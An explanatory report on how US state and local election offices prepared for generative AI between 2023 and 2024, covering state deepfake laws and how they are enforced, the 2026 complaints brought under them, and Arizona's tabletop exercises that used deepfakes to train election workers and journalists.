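# State election offices and generative AI: what they did from 2023 to 2024, and what it shows about governing more advanced AI

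## Who runs American elections, and what generative AI changed for them

State governments and thousands of county, city and township offices run American elections for president, Congress and school boards, with no national office in charge. In 2023 and 2024 these offices had to prepare for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Almost anyone could now make a convincing fake recording of an election official announcing the wrong polling hours. Officials rehearsed for such emergencies, warned voters and asked AI companies for help. Legislatures, attorneys general and federal agencies also acted, each with different powers.

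### States, counties and townships

Under Article I of the US Constitution, state legislatures set the times, places and manner of congressional elections, but Congress may change most of those rules. It has used that power to set minimum standards, for example on how states maintain their lists of registered voters. Beyond those standards, states mostly make the rules, and localities mostly carry them out and pay for them, according to *The State and Local Role in Election Administration* (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

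Federal law requires every state to name a chief election official. According to *Election Administration at State and Local Levels*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, voters elect this official in 33 states, and the governor, the legislature or a state board makes the choice in the others. The elected official is usually the secretary of state, who may also handle business filings and state archives. The chief election official keeps the statewide voter registration database, trains local officials, oversees the testing of voting equipment and passes on federal grants. The official has less authority than the title suggests, and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025) calls the job "an oversight or advisory role". Most chief election officials belong to one of the two major parties, and many won the post on a party ticket,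 so publicly correcting a false claim may help or hurt their own side.

Local election offices register voters, print ballots, hire poll workers, run polling places and count the votes. Counties usually run these offices, though cities and townships do in New England and parts of the Midwest. In 26 states one person, typically a county clerk, is in charge locally. Eight states use a board, and 16 split the work. In Alabama, for example, the sheriff, the probate judge, the circuit court clerk and a board of registrars share it.

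Sources disagree on the number of local election offices. NCSL and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Helping America Vote* (2025) reported more than 8,000 jurisdictions, while the Commission's website gave more than 10,000 the same year. Townships probably account for most of the gap. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (2013) reported 10,072 jurisdictions, of which about 6,900 were townships in seven states. In at least one of those states, Minnesota, county auditors handle elections for most places. A fair estimate is between 8,000 and 10,000. The smallest jurisdictions have fewer than 100 registered voters, while Los Angeles County has more than 5.8 million. Three-quarters of local election officials together serve 8% of the country's voters.

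Several other bodies shape elections without running them. The legislature writes the election statutes and can delegate some decisions to the chief election official. It can also make publishing a deepfake an offense, as a few legislatures began to do in 2019. The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can bring cases under such laws and defends them in court. Depending on the state, the secretary of state, an elections board or a separate ethics commission enforces campaign finance rules, so a dispute over an AI-made campaign advertisement can go to an ethics commission.

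Courts settle disputes over election results and can strike down election rules, as a federal appeals court did in 2016 with North Carolina's voter identification law. They also intervene when local officials refuse to carry out their duties. Some officials declined to certify results in 2022, but those attempts failed largely because judges acted quickly and found no evidence to support them, according to *The ASD AI Election Security Handbook* (Gorman and Levine, 2024), a guide for election officials from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group.

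### Federal help without federal command

Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2002, after Florida's disputed presidential count in 2000. Lawmakers argued over whether the agency should be able to compel states or only support them, and chose support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)* (2026), the EAC may issue binding rules on only two matters: a report to Congress on voter registration and the federal mail-in registration form. Its voting machine standards and the advice it collects and shares are voluntary.

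Federal help with election security came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Hackers, apparently working for the Russian government, had attacked state and local election systems in 2016, and in January 2017 the department classed those systems as critical infrastructure. The change gave the department no regulatory authority over elections, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2019), but it did give election offices priority for help. Some state officials had feared a federal takeover. By 2023 CISA would scan an office's network for weaknesses, send advisers, train staff and help after a break-in, all for free, and the department described these services as "strictly voluntary". That year CISA also placed election security advisers in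 each of its ten regions.

Election officials can use voluntary help only if they know about it. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) that only 29% of local election officials surveyed in April 2023 knew about CISA's vulnerability scans.

The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC) also had limited reach. A council of federal, state and local officials set it up in 2018 to give election offices round-the-clock threat monitoring, practice exercises and help with incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Election Infrastructure Subsector* (2020). The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS) ran it. CIS's chief executive, John Gilligan, wrote in *Making a Difference and Building Capacity in 2023* that it had more than 3,700 member organizations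 by the end of 2023. Even if all of them had been local election offices, more than half of local offices would not have been members.

State officials could also share information and copy one another's practices through two associations of their own. Secretaries of state belong to the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), while the officials who direct state elections have a separate body, the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED). Neither can give its members orders.

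The Justice Department can sue a state that breaks federal voting law, but Congress wrote none of the main voting statutes with AI in mind. So in 2023, no federal agency or national association could order a county clerk to prepare for deepfakes. They could offer advice and services, many of which shrank or ended in 2025 and 2026.

### What officials expected from generative AI

CISA (2024) told election officials that generative AI is software that uses statistical models to learn patterns in existing data and create new content. A person types a request and gets back an essay, a picture or a voice. A deepfake is realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. CISA's definition also includes text, while CIS's *Election Security Spotlight* limited the word to videos of recognizable people. That leaves out audio, which had already caused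 trouble abroad. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread online in which a party leader and a journalist appeared to discuss rigging the vote. Millions heard it despite the efforts of fact-checkers, Gorman and Levine write.

In January 2024, CISA judged that, overall, generative AI would probably bring no new risks to that year's election but might amplify old ones. The lists of risks from CISA, the Brennan Center and the Alliance for Securing Democracy overlap heavily.

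The most obvious fear was that chatbots, cloned voices or fake news articles would spread false information about when, where and how to vote. People had lied about polling places long before AI, but the new tools made such lies easier to produce and could deliver them in the voice of someone the voter trusted.

Officials also worried about fabricated evidence of fraud. Many challenges to the 2020 and 2022 results failed because the challengers had no proof, but with an image or video generator, a losing candidate could fabricate it. The Brennan Center gave the example of someone obtaining real footage of election workers through a public records law and altering it so that the workers seem to be destroying ballots. Generative AI also makes it easier to dismiss real evidence as AI-made, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

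Officials also expected to be impersonated. They explain procedures in public as part of their job, which leaves plenty of recordings to copy, and a few seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice. An impersonator might mislead voters or phone a colleague and ask for a password. Election websites could be copied too, and in 2023 only about one in four election offices used a .gov address, which only verified government bodies can hold. CISA also warned that people could make compromising fake videos to harass or discredit officials.

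After the 2020 election, activists who believed it was stolen flooded election offices with public records requests, often sending the same text to many counties. When requests were identical, the state could draft one reply for every county or take over answering them. Generative AI can produce hundreds of requests that all differ, which makes this shared response unworkable. Mark Earley, who supervises elections in Leon County, Florida, told the Brennan Center that he worried about this. Of the risks to election offices, this one fits least well with CISA's view that AI only amplifies old risks, because the greater volume and variety would defeat the usual response. CISA itself warned of a similar tactic by telephone, in which fake callers tie up an office's lines.

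The last item on the usual list was better phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Shortly before the 2016 election, Russian military intelligence sent 122 local election officials infected emails disguised as messages from a voting technology supplier, and hackers got into two county offices. Language models can write such messages without the clumsy English that often gave them away.

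Few experts expected AI to change vote totals. The Brennan Center estimated that about 93% of voters cast paper ballots in 2022, so officials could check machine counts against paper. Gorman and Levine thought AI-assisted attacks were unlikely to stop people from voting or prevent an accurate count where offices had paper ballots and sound audits. They worried more about attacks that only appear to succeed but make voters doubt the result. Warnings about AI can also create doubt. David Triplett, elections manager for Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered whether talk of AI's power was "fueling even more paranoia and confusion" about elections.

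### Small offices, and the secretaries' meeting of July 2023

When secretaries of state met in Washington in July 2023 for NASS's summer conference, false information and AI were among their main concerns, Christina Cassidy reported for the Associated Press. Steve Simon of Minnesota said he was planning for communication channels full of falsehoods. Jena Griswold of Colorado had set up a working group to work through possible AI risks. Jocelyn Benson of Michigan wanted state and federal rules requiring labels on AI-made content, along with public education, because "we can't necessarily put the genie back in the bottle".

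Secretaries of state disagreed about how far government should go in countering false content online. A federal judge in Louisiana had just restricted federal agencies' contacts with social media companies over such content, and an appeals court had temporarily paused the order. Arizona's Adrian Fontes, a Democrat, pointed out that the order did not cover state officials and said he would keep talking to whomever he liked. West Virginia's Mac Warner, a Republican, praised the ruling and called federal interference a far bigger story than the cybersecurity topics on the program. Frank LaRose of Ohio, also a Republican, preferred a method that needed no contact with the platforms. His staff had stamped "false" across a misleading post, reposted it and alerted local news outlets.

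For many election offices, staffing was a more basic problem than AI. Al Schmidt, Pennsylvania's chief election official, said the most dangerous thing was losing experienced workers at a time when people took every mistake for malice. According to the Brennan Center, nearly half of election offices had at most one full-time employee, and nearly a third had none. *Workload and Staffing*, from the Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC) at Reed College, reports that 93% of the smallest jurisdictions have five or fewer staff, while 84% of the largest have more than 50.

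Hiring was also difficult. EVIC's *2023 LEO Survey Report* (2023) found that applicants saw election jobs as underpaid, and that job classifications left out the technical skills that would justify higher pay. Gorman and Levine describe the typical local official as a woman over 50 without a college degree who had already taken on cybersecurity and then public health because of successive crises.

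Election offices were short of money because of how elections are funded. Congress provides no regular funding for elections. It put billions of dollars into them after 2002 and has added security grants since 2018, but states need not pass those grants on to local offices. In a 2018 federal survey, 24 of the 46 states that replied gave localities no financial help to buy voting equipment. A county that has to pay for its own ballot scanners is unlikely to have much left for AI training.

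### What an election office can do about AI on its own

AI governance means the rules, warnings, drills and agreements that shape how people make or use AI. An election office can issue some of these itself.

An election office can warn voters without anyone's permission. It is the authority on polling places and deadlines, and it can tell voters in advance what a fake might look like and where to check. Drills are nearly as easy if the office can spare the staff for a day, since it can run its own or join one that the state or a federal agency organizes.

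An agreement requires the other side's consent, so an AI company can refuse a chief election official's request to send users with voting questions to an official website. Agreements between public agencies can go further. In 2016, Connecticut's secretary of state and motor vehicle department were able to set up automatic voter registration by signing a memorandum because each already had the legal authority for its part.

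An election office's power is most limited in making rules. It can bind its own staff, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login or, as CISA advised, a changing passphrase that only authorized people know. The chief election official may also write regulations where a statute delegates that authority. But the office cannot on its own fine the maker of a deepfake, order a platform to take one down or tell a company how to train its models. It can, however, ask the legislature for a law. As Oregon's secretary of state, Kate Brown had a bill on automatic voter registration filed for the 2015 session, and she signed it after becoming governor. Most officials who wanted rules on election deepfakes had to persuade a legislature.

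## State laws on election deepfakes, 2019 to 2024

Texas passed the first state law against election deepfakes in June 2019, and California followed in October, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan passed similar laws in 2023, and 20 states had them by the November 2024 presidential election. Most of these laws protect candidates more than the voting process, and only a few give election offices a direct role in enforcement.

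### From 2 states to 31

In *Regulating the Use of AI in Elections*, a memo for Montana legislators, Power (2024) listed the five early states and added that Wisconsin already had a law it could use. Under the 1973 statute, anyone who knowingly publishes a false representation about a candidate to affect the vote can face a $1,000 fine, six months in jail or both, whatever technology they used. Wisconsin legislators still passed a separate AI law in March 2024.

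Most of the new laws came that spring. Twelve states enacted one between March and May, according to the dates in the *Tracker*, a list of state bills kept by the advocacy group Public Citizen. The total was about 15 in mid-May and 17 at the end of the month. Hawaii, New Hampshire and Delaware brought it to 20 before the election.

Both parties supported the bills. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, counted ten of the 20 states as Democratic-controlled and eight as Republican-controlled. In the other two, Arizona and Wisconsin, Republican legislatures passed the bills and Democratic governors signed them. In 13 states the bills won more than 90% of the votes cast. Louisiana's Jeff Landry was the only governor to veto such a bill in 2024, citing the First Amendment. Louisiana enacted a labelling law two years later.

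Counts since the election differ, mainly because of two states. Massachusetts passed a law in November 2024 that expired the following February, and a court struck down Hawaii's. By the tracker's entries, 33 states have enacted a law at some point, or 31 without those two. NCSL also counted 31 in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Public Citizen counted 30 in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, issued when Maryland's governor signed a bill in May 2026, a month before Louisiana acted. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* gave 28 for January 2026, apparently including both Massachusetts and Hawaii.

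People who track these laws also classify them differently. A disclosure law allows an election deepfake if it carries a label, while a prohibition law bans certain deepfakes even with one. Among the first 20 states, the R Street Institute counted 18 disclosure states and two prohibition states, Texas and Minnesota. A few months later, its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) listed 17 and three. The difference is California, whose legislature tried in September 2024 to move from requiring labels to a ban, which a federal judge soon blocked.

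As of June 2026, NCSL counted 28 states that require disclosure of election deepfakes and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) that prohibit them. *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, also lists Oregon as prohibiting them. That looks like a mistake, since Oregon's act requires only a statement that the image or recording has been manipulated.

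### What the laws cover

The table compares five of the laws. Its sources are the acts and summaries that Wangen (2024) gathered for Wyoming legislators in *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation*, and three statutes: Minnesota's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, and Arizona's *Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions* and *Failure to file; penalties; notice; suspension*.

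| State | Type | Media | What the person must know or intend | Window | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Prohibition | Video | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | 30 days before an election | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| Minnesota | Prohibition | Video, audio, images | Knowledge or reckless disregard that it is a deepfake, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | From the start of absentee voting, or 90 days before a party's nominating convention | Usually up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine |
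| Arizona | Disclosure | Video, audio, images | Knowledge that it is a deceptive deepfake, plus intent to injure the candidate's reputation and to mislead | 90 days before an election | $10 a day for 15 days, then $25 a day |
| Colorado | Disclosure | Video, audio, images | Knowledge or reckless disregard that the candidate did not say or do it | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | At least $100, or at least 10% of the money spent on promotion |
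| Oregon | Disclosure | Video, audio, images | None stated | None | Up to $10,000 |

The Texas law, written in 2019 with video in mind, does not cover cloned voices such as the one in the robocall that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024. Idaho's law covers audio and video but not still pictures. Most of the newer laws cover all three.

States also differ on how much AI must have contributed. Colorado requires disclosure only if generative AI changed the meaning a reasonable person would take from the content, so a campaign that uses AI to brighten a photograph has nothing to disclose. In Minnesota, the fake must have depended substantially on technical means rather than on a human impersonator, so a deepfake made with ordinary editing software could qualify.

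The rules on knowledge and intent determine how hard a case is to prove. In Oregon, a complainant need only show that a campaign communication contained an unlabelled realistic fake. Colorado also requires proof that the person who spread it knew the scene was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Arizona requires proof of intent to harm the candidate and mislead the audience. Its labelling law covers only people who both create and distribute a fake, so it does not apply to someone who reposts another person's deepfake. In Colorado and Minnesota, anyone who knowingly spreads one can be liable.

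Minnesota narrowed its law a year after passing it. The 2023 version covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that an item was a deepfake, and it applied for 90 days before any election. An amendment effective July 1, 2024, which AGORA's *Minnesota House Bill 4772* reproduces, replaced that test with reckless disregard and tied the window to absentee voting or party conventions. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *Locations and Methods for Absentee Voting in Person* (2025), absentee voting starts 46 days before an election. The protected period for most general elections therefore shrank by about six weeks. The amendment also increased the punishment for candidates by requiring anyone convicted while a candidate for state or local office to forfeit the nomination or the office.

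Windows vary because legislators were weighing the harm of restricting political speech against the harm of leaving more of the campaign uncovered. A shorter window restricts less speech, which makes the law easier to defend in court. California's legislature chose 60 days before the election in 2019 and 120 days in its 2024 law, which was blocked. Part of the 2024 law also applied for 60 days after the election. Kentucky later chose 45 days. In states with short windows, some people who vote early or by mail may cast their ballots before the window opens or soon after.

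Colorado has the most detailed labeling rules. The label must state that the material has been edited and that it "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". On screen, it must be at least as large as the largest other text. In a recording, a speaker must read it at the beginning and the end, in the same pitch, speed and volume as the rest. If the recording is longer than two minutes, the label must also be read at intervals of no more than a minute. The file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, must contain the label, the name of the AI tool and the time the fake was made. Arizona requires only a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure that a reasonable person would understand.

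Arizona, Colorado and Oregon exempt satire and parody. Minnesota does not, although its definition covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. The state's only exemption is for broadcasters that federal law requires to carry a candidate's advertisement. Colorado and Oregon also exempt news programs that tell the audience there are doubts about a recording, publications that state the recording is inaccurate, and stations that are paid to air it.

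All three of those labelling states exempt online platforms for material that users post, in line with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from much of this liability. Arizona and Colorado also exempt the companies that provide the AI tools. California passed a law requiring large platforms to block deceptive election content, but a federal court struck it down. The person who makes or posts a fake therefore bears nearly all the legal risk, rather than the businesses whose software produced and spread it.

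The laws are also a poor match for what election offices feared. One of the main worries in 2023 was a fake recording of an official announcing the wrong polling hours. Arizona's labelling law applies only to deepfakes of candidates on the ballot. Oregon's applies only to messages for or against a candidate or ballot measure, so it doesn't cover a false announcement about polling hours. Colorado's counts current officeholders as candidates, so it might cover a fake of an elected county clerk but probably not one of an appointed elections director. Of the five laws in the table, Minnesota's comes closest to covering fakes of election officials, because it protects anyone depicted without consent if the maker intended to influence an election.

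Officials have other laws to use against that kind of fake. Minnesota law, for example, already made it a crime to mislead people about who can vote, or when and where, in order to stop them from voting, whatever the technology used. Colorado's legislature was mainly concerned with candidates. Its bill's opening declaration compares a deepfake to a video of a person forced to speak, and emphasizes damage to a candidate's reputation.

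### Whether labels help voters

Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people who see a label will give less weight to what they are watching. In *Deepfakes in Elections*, a 2025 NCSL presentation to Vermont legislators, Underhill and Kuckuk warned that research had not clearly shown this. They cited *In Disclaimers We Trust*, an October 2024 study by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, and summarized the findings on labels: the effects are small, the wording matters, and a label may hurt the campaign that uses it.

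If labels make voters trust a campaign somewhat less, an honest campaign loses that trust even when its AI images deceive nobody, while a dishonest one can leave the label off and risk a fine, which in Arizona starts at $10 a day. Small penalties might still deter established candidates, who would not want headlines about breaking an election law, but anonymous accounts have much less to lose.

Another problem, according to a 2025 analysis by the think tank R Street, is that voters who learn that AI-made content carries a label may conclude that unlabelled content is genuine, though most false political material lies outside any of these laws. The worry is reasonable, but R Street argues it from logic and cites no experiment showing that voters make this inference. R Street also objects that labelling rules push courts and regulators into judging what is true in a campaign.

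Supporters can answer that campaigns already accept disclosure rules on who paid for an advertisement, and that a label leaves the speech in circulation. In Louisiana, a campaign can keep running a fabricated video of its opponent as long as the video carries the warning. Public Citizen's main argument is that a deepfake could appear hours before the polls open, leaving no time to debunk it. A label would help in that case only if the person who made the fake chose to add one.

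### Who enforces the laws

R Street found that 13 of the first 20 states relied on civil penalties alone, two on criminal penalties alone, and five on both. In civil enforcement, the person shown in the deepfake usually asks a court to prohibit further distribution. In Idaho the candidate can also sue for damages. In Utah the person depicted can sue the creator or sponsor, and the court may impose up to $1,000 for each violation. Only the government can bring a criminal case, so under a purely criminal law a candidate has to persuade a prosecutor to act.

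Colorado gives its chief election official the largest role. Under the Secretary of State's guidance, anyone who believes that someone has broken the law may file a written complaint with the office. Staff first decide whether the complaint describes a possible violation. If it does, the office presumes under *8 Colo. Code Regs. § 1505-6-25* that generative AI made or changed the material, unless the person who spread it provides substantial evidence of how it was made. Complainants therefore don't have to prove how a stranger made a video, which is the hardest point to prove. The presumption is enough to take the case to a hearing officer, who decides it and sets the fine.

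In the bill's fiscal note, legislative staff predicted high compliance (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). They expected existing employees and a hearing officer already under contract to handle any extra complaints, with no additional money for the Department of State. Regardless of the secretary's process, a candidate can also sue for an injunction and damages, but must prove the violation in court by clear and convincing evidence.

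In Oregon, any voter may file a complaint, though not anonymously, and the secretary of state must investigate it immediately. The secretary can then ask a circuit court to stop the violation, and the court must give the case priority. The court, not the secretary, can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000, though Wangen's summary gives the limit as $1,000. If the complaint concerns the secretary of state, a candidate for that office or anyone supporting them, the attorney general handles it instead.

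Arizona's labelling law does not specify which office enforces it. Violators face the same daily fine that campaign committees pay for filing late reports, and Wangen interprets the law as making the fine payable to the filing officer, the official who receives those reports. A second Arizona law, enacted the same month, lets candidates go directly to court and ask a judge to declare that a recording is a digital impersonation. The judge must rule within two days, not counting weekends and holidays. Other Arizona citizens can also use the law, but to get a quick ruling they must show something more, such as irreparable harm to their reputation. An election official whose voice someone had cloned might qualify for a quick ruling.

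Minnesota's deepfake law gives the secretary of state no enforcement power. The attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted or an injured candidate can seek an injunction, and prosecutors bring criminal cases. R Street also lists Alabama, Hawaii and Mississippi among the states where certain public officials could seek an injunction. Depending on the state, the official may be the attorney general, the secretary of state or a local government's attorney.

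In other states, bodies that do not run elections handle enforcement. Wisconsin's ethics commission receives complaints there. Under Montana's 2025 law, the commissioner of political practices can investigate and fine a first offender up to $500, and must refer repeat offenders to prosecutors.

### One fake video under four sets of rules

Suppose someone makes a realistic video in which a candidate for a state legislature admits to taking a bribe. The maker knows it is false and wants the candidate to lose. The video goes online without a label 70 days before a general election, with all the 2024 laws in force.

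In Minnesota the post is probably not a crime, because absentee voting is still 24 days away and the parties have normally held their conventions by this point. It would have been an offense under the 2023 wording. If the maker shares the video again after absentee voting opens, the law applies even if the video is labeled. It is less clear whether leaving an old post online counts as spreading it, and a court would have to decide. The candidate can seek a court order before absentee voting opens, because a judge can issue one against a person who seems about to break the law.

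In Arizona the post breaks the labelling law, because it falls inside the 90-day window and the maker had the required knowledge and intent. If the video stays up for all 70 days, the fine is $1,525, made up of $150 for the first 15 days and $1,375 for the other 55. The candidate would probably gain more from the other law. Under it, a judge could declare the video fake within days if the candidate has clear and convincing evidence, and the campaign could show that ruling to reporters and voters. The judge could not order the video's removal or award damages, because those remedies are only for sexual material depicting people who are not public figures.

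The post is also unlawful in Colorado, and any viewer can report it to the secretary of state. The fine is at least $100 if the maker spent nothing on promotion, and at least $2,000 if the maker spent $20,000 on advertising. In either case, the hearing officer can set a higher fine if many people saw the video. The candidate can meanwhile ask a district court to stop the distribution, and the court must hear the request as early as it practically can.

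Georgia has no election deepfake law. Its House passed a bill in February 2024, but the Senate tabled it in March, and a later bill failed in January 2026. A candidate shown in a deepfake there could sue for defamation, but such suits are slow and hard for a public figure to win. The campaign could also ask the platform to remove the video under the platform's rules, or publish a denial.

### Few cases in 2024, more in 2026

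Apparently no one was fined or convicted under any of the 20 laws during the 2024 campaign. Some of the laws were only weeks or months old, and campaigns gave enforcers few cases to pursue. Underhill and Kuckuk told Vermont legislators in 2025 that campaigns were not yet using deepfakes much, and R Street saw little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 race as much as people had feared.

Complaints became more common in the 2026 midterm campaign. AI-made political ads, including one that showed a fist fight between candidates, were testing Michigan's 2023 law (Hermani 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*). In August the chair of New York's Democratic Party filed a complaint alleging that Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive, had run AI-generated campaign ads without the clear notice that state law requires (Hughes 2026, *Democrats file complaint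 over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*).

In Texas, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint against the incumbent, Dan Patrick, over two AI attack ads. Freemon and Dial (2026) reported the complaint in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* on September 22, six weeks before the election. The state's deepfake law covers only the 30 days before an election.

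Candidates also turned to private lawyers, Walker (2026) reported in October in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, received a cease-and-desist letter from his opponent's campaign over AI-generated posts, and an Eau Claire resident later complained to the state ethics panel about one of his ads, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026).

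The first complaint under Colorado's 2024 deepfake disclosure law came on August 5, 2026, just over two years after the law took effect (Wilson 2026, *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law*). Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator and one of the law's sponsors, complained about a 45-second video from the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank that was campaigning against a tax measure she had sponsored. The video showed her as a grocery clerk who refuses to give a customer change because management has decided to keep it for education.

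For about three seconds, the video showed a label in small text that read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" The label had neither the wording nor the size that Colorado requires, and other text in the video was much larger. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) treated the dispute as precedent-setting.

The hearing officer dismissed the complaint, ruling that the video was parody and satire, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). Kipp cannot refile it, and two other deepfake complaints were still pending. The ruling may be right, since few viewers would think that a senator had taken a job at a supermarket. But it means a campaign can avoid Colorado's labeling rules if its fake is absurd enough. Focal News reported the outcome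 on November 25, three weeks after the election and almost four months after the complaint.

Election officials in Minnesota had expected delays of this kind. *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), a one-page guide from the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, tells people to report suspected deepfakes to local law enforcement but warns that an investigation may take longer than the time left before an election. The guide describes the 2023 version of the law, so anyone still using it in the autumn of 2024 would have had the wrong dates. Its practical advice, which did not depend on the dates, was that officials should give the public the correct information if a deepfake contains false information about voting. The secretary's office offered to help local offices do that and get the fake out of circulation.

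## Tabletop exercises, December 2023 to summer 2024

An investigation under a deepfake law could outlast the campaign, so an election office that faced a fake recording in October would have to respond on its own, within hours. Officials prepared for this with tabletop exercises, drills in which people talk through an invented emergency. Arizona held the first exercise with AI-made disruptions in December 2023. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, held five between April and July 2024.

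### How a tabletop exercise works

Organizers write a scenario, such as a fictional county six months before a presidential election, and divide the participants into teams. Most people play their own jobs. Partway through, the organizers introduce new events, called injects, such as a phone call, a news report or an email. Each team decides what to do, whom to tell and what to say in public, often before it knows whether the news is true. Afterward everyone reviews the decisions and lists the gaps, such as a missing phone number or an unwritten procedure. No one touches real voting equipment, so mistakes do no harm.

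Arizona already had a game of this kind. Under Katie Hobbs, the previous secretary of state, county teams received a budget too small to buy all the protections on offer, the news outlet Arizona Agenda reported. A team that bought anti-phishing training avoided the phishing attack but might have no money left for public education and then face rumors and protests. Ken Matta, the state security officer who designed the game, said no set of purchases would win it. The 2019 version focused on false information, and a later one on computer failures and violence. In the later game's scenario, someone smeared feces over a polling place. Officials realized that poll workers could not safely clean it up, and some counties considered putting professional cleaners on standby.

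### Arizona's two days in December 2023

Adrian Fontes, who succeeded Hobbs as Arizona's secretary of state, added generative AI to the tabletop exercises. His office held the exercise at a hotel in Mesa, near Phoenix, on December 15 and 16, 2023, and invited all 15 counties, according to its press release, *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop*. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) reported that 14 counties attended. YourValley's *Arizona officials combat AI election misinformation with bills, security trainings* reported that all 15 did, but its count covered several sessions together.

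Scripps News reported that more than 150 election workers took part. Most sat in ten county teams of eight to ten people, drawn from election offices, county IT departments, police and emergency management. Separate tables represented the secretary of state's office, voting equipment vendors and law enforcement. Three outside groups helped design the event: the Brennan Center, the Elections Group (which advises election offices) and the Institute for the Future (a nonprofit research organization whose staff made the deepfakes). OpenAI and Microsoft also sent people.

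The Arizona Secretary of State's slides, *Arizona Statewide Election Security TTX 2023* (2023), describe the rules. Each team had a fictional county and $30,000 to spend before Election Day. The first afternoon covered the six months before the election, with 15 minutes for each month. The second morning covered Election Day, with about four and a half minutes for each hour. Play took about three hours of the two-day event, and talks and discussion filled the rest. Facilitators delivered the injects (scripted events) and recorded what each team did, but never gave answers. People playing reporters walked around asking awkward questions.

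The organizers made fakes of people the participants knew. CyberScoop's *Training days* (2024) described a video of an official from a state election nonprofit throwing ballots in the garbage, and an image of Michael Moore, Arizona's chief information security officer for elections, planting a bomb at the company that prints the state's ballots. In a phone call, the cloned voice of a state employee asked for passwords to voter registration databases. Dana Lewis, the Pinal County recorder, let Hoo's team at the Institute for the Future use a 30-second clip of her to make a fake in which she spoke German and Chinese.

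Other fakes imitated routine messages, according to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024). Fake voicemails from state staff told offices to keep polling places open because of nonexistent court orders. Callers with AI-generated voices complained that their ballots had not arrived. A post that seemed to come from Fontes's account warned that immigration officers would be near the polls. Harris and colleagues write that the organizers used free or cheap tools that needed no special skill, and that officials destroyed the deepfakes afterward to prevent misuse.

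The event had opened with a video of Fontes welcoming everyone and wishing them luck. That video was also a fake, which the real Fontes revealed only at the end of the second day. Nobody was fooled this time when a second fake Fontes closed the event by saying he would watch his son play ice hockey on the frozen lake behind his house in Phoenix.

The welcome video showed that a deepfake could pass unnoticed in a room full of election officials. But the officials didn't have to act on it, so they had little reason to check it. A cloned voice asking for a password is a harder test, and the organizers did not publish how many teams gave one up. In January 2024, Fontes said on the radio that the exercise tested whether people would "fall into the traps that were set" (KTAR News, *Arizona training election employees, law enforcement on AI hoaxes, deep fakes*, 2024).

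There is some evidence that participants changed their behavior during the game. By the second day, many were asking callers for credentials and checking messages in group chats they had set up with the secretary of state's office and the police. By then, however, they had heard talks on voice-cloning scams and had been tricked for hours in the game. People working in a county office on an ordinary day get much less warning.

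### Sessions for journalists and police

Fontes's office repeated the game for journalists on May 9, 2024. Fontes reasoned that election offices reach the public largely through the press, so reporters should know how elections work before something goes wrong. This time the fake Fontes had a large label saying it was AI-generated.

Jerod MacDonald-Evoy of the *Arizona Mirror* played an official of the fictional Citrus County, alongside reporters from NPR and *The New York Times*. *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2024) reports that most protections cost between $3,000 and $10,000, and the cheapest cost $250. The team first received a news story about election workers quitting, and bought mental health support for its staff. Then hundreds of near-identical records requests arrived, and the team ignored them to work on other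 problems. Later it added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated users, to its records request page.

The team dealt well with a voicemail, apparently from a senior state official, that followed up on an email asking for a username and password. The email had looked suspicious and the voice sounded wrong, so they called the official to check. MacDonald-Evoy had argued against spending money on crisis communications, and regretted it when false information in Spanish began to spread on WhatsApp. Two months before the imaginary election, the money ran out. The team asked the county and the federal government for more, and an experienced elections director at the table told them getting it would take a very long time.

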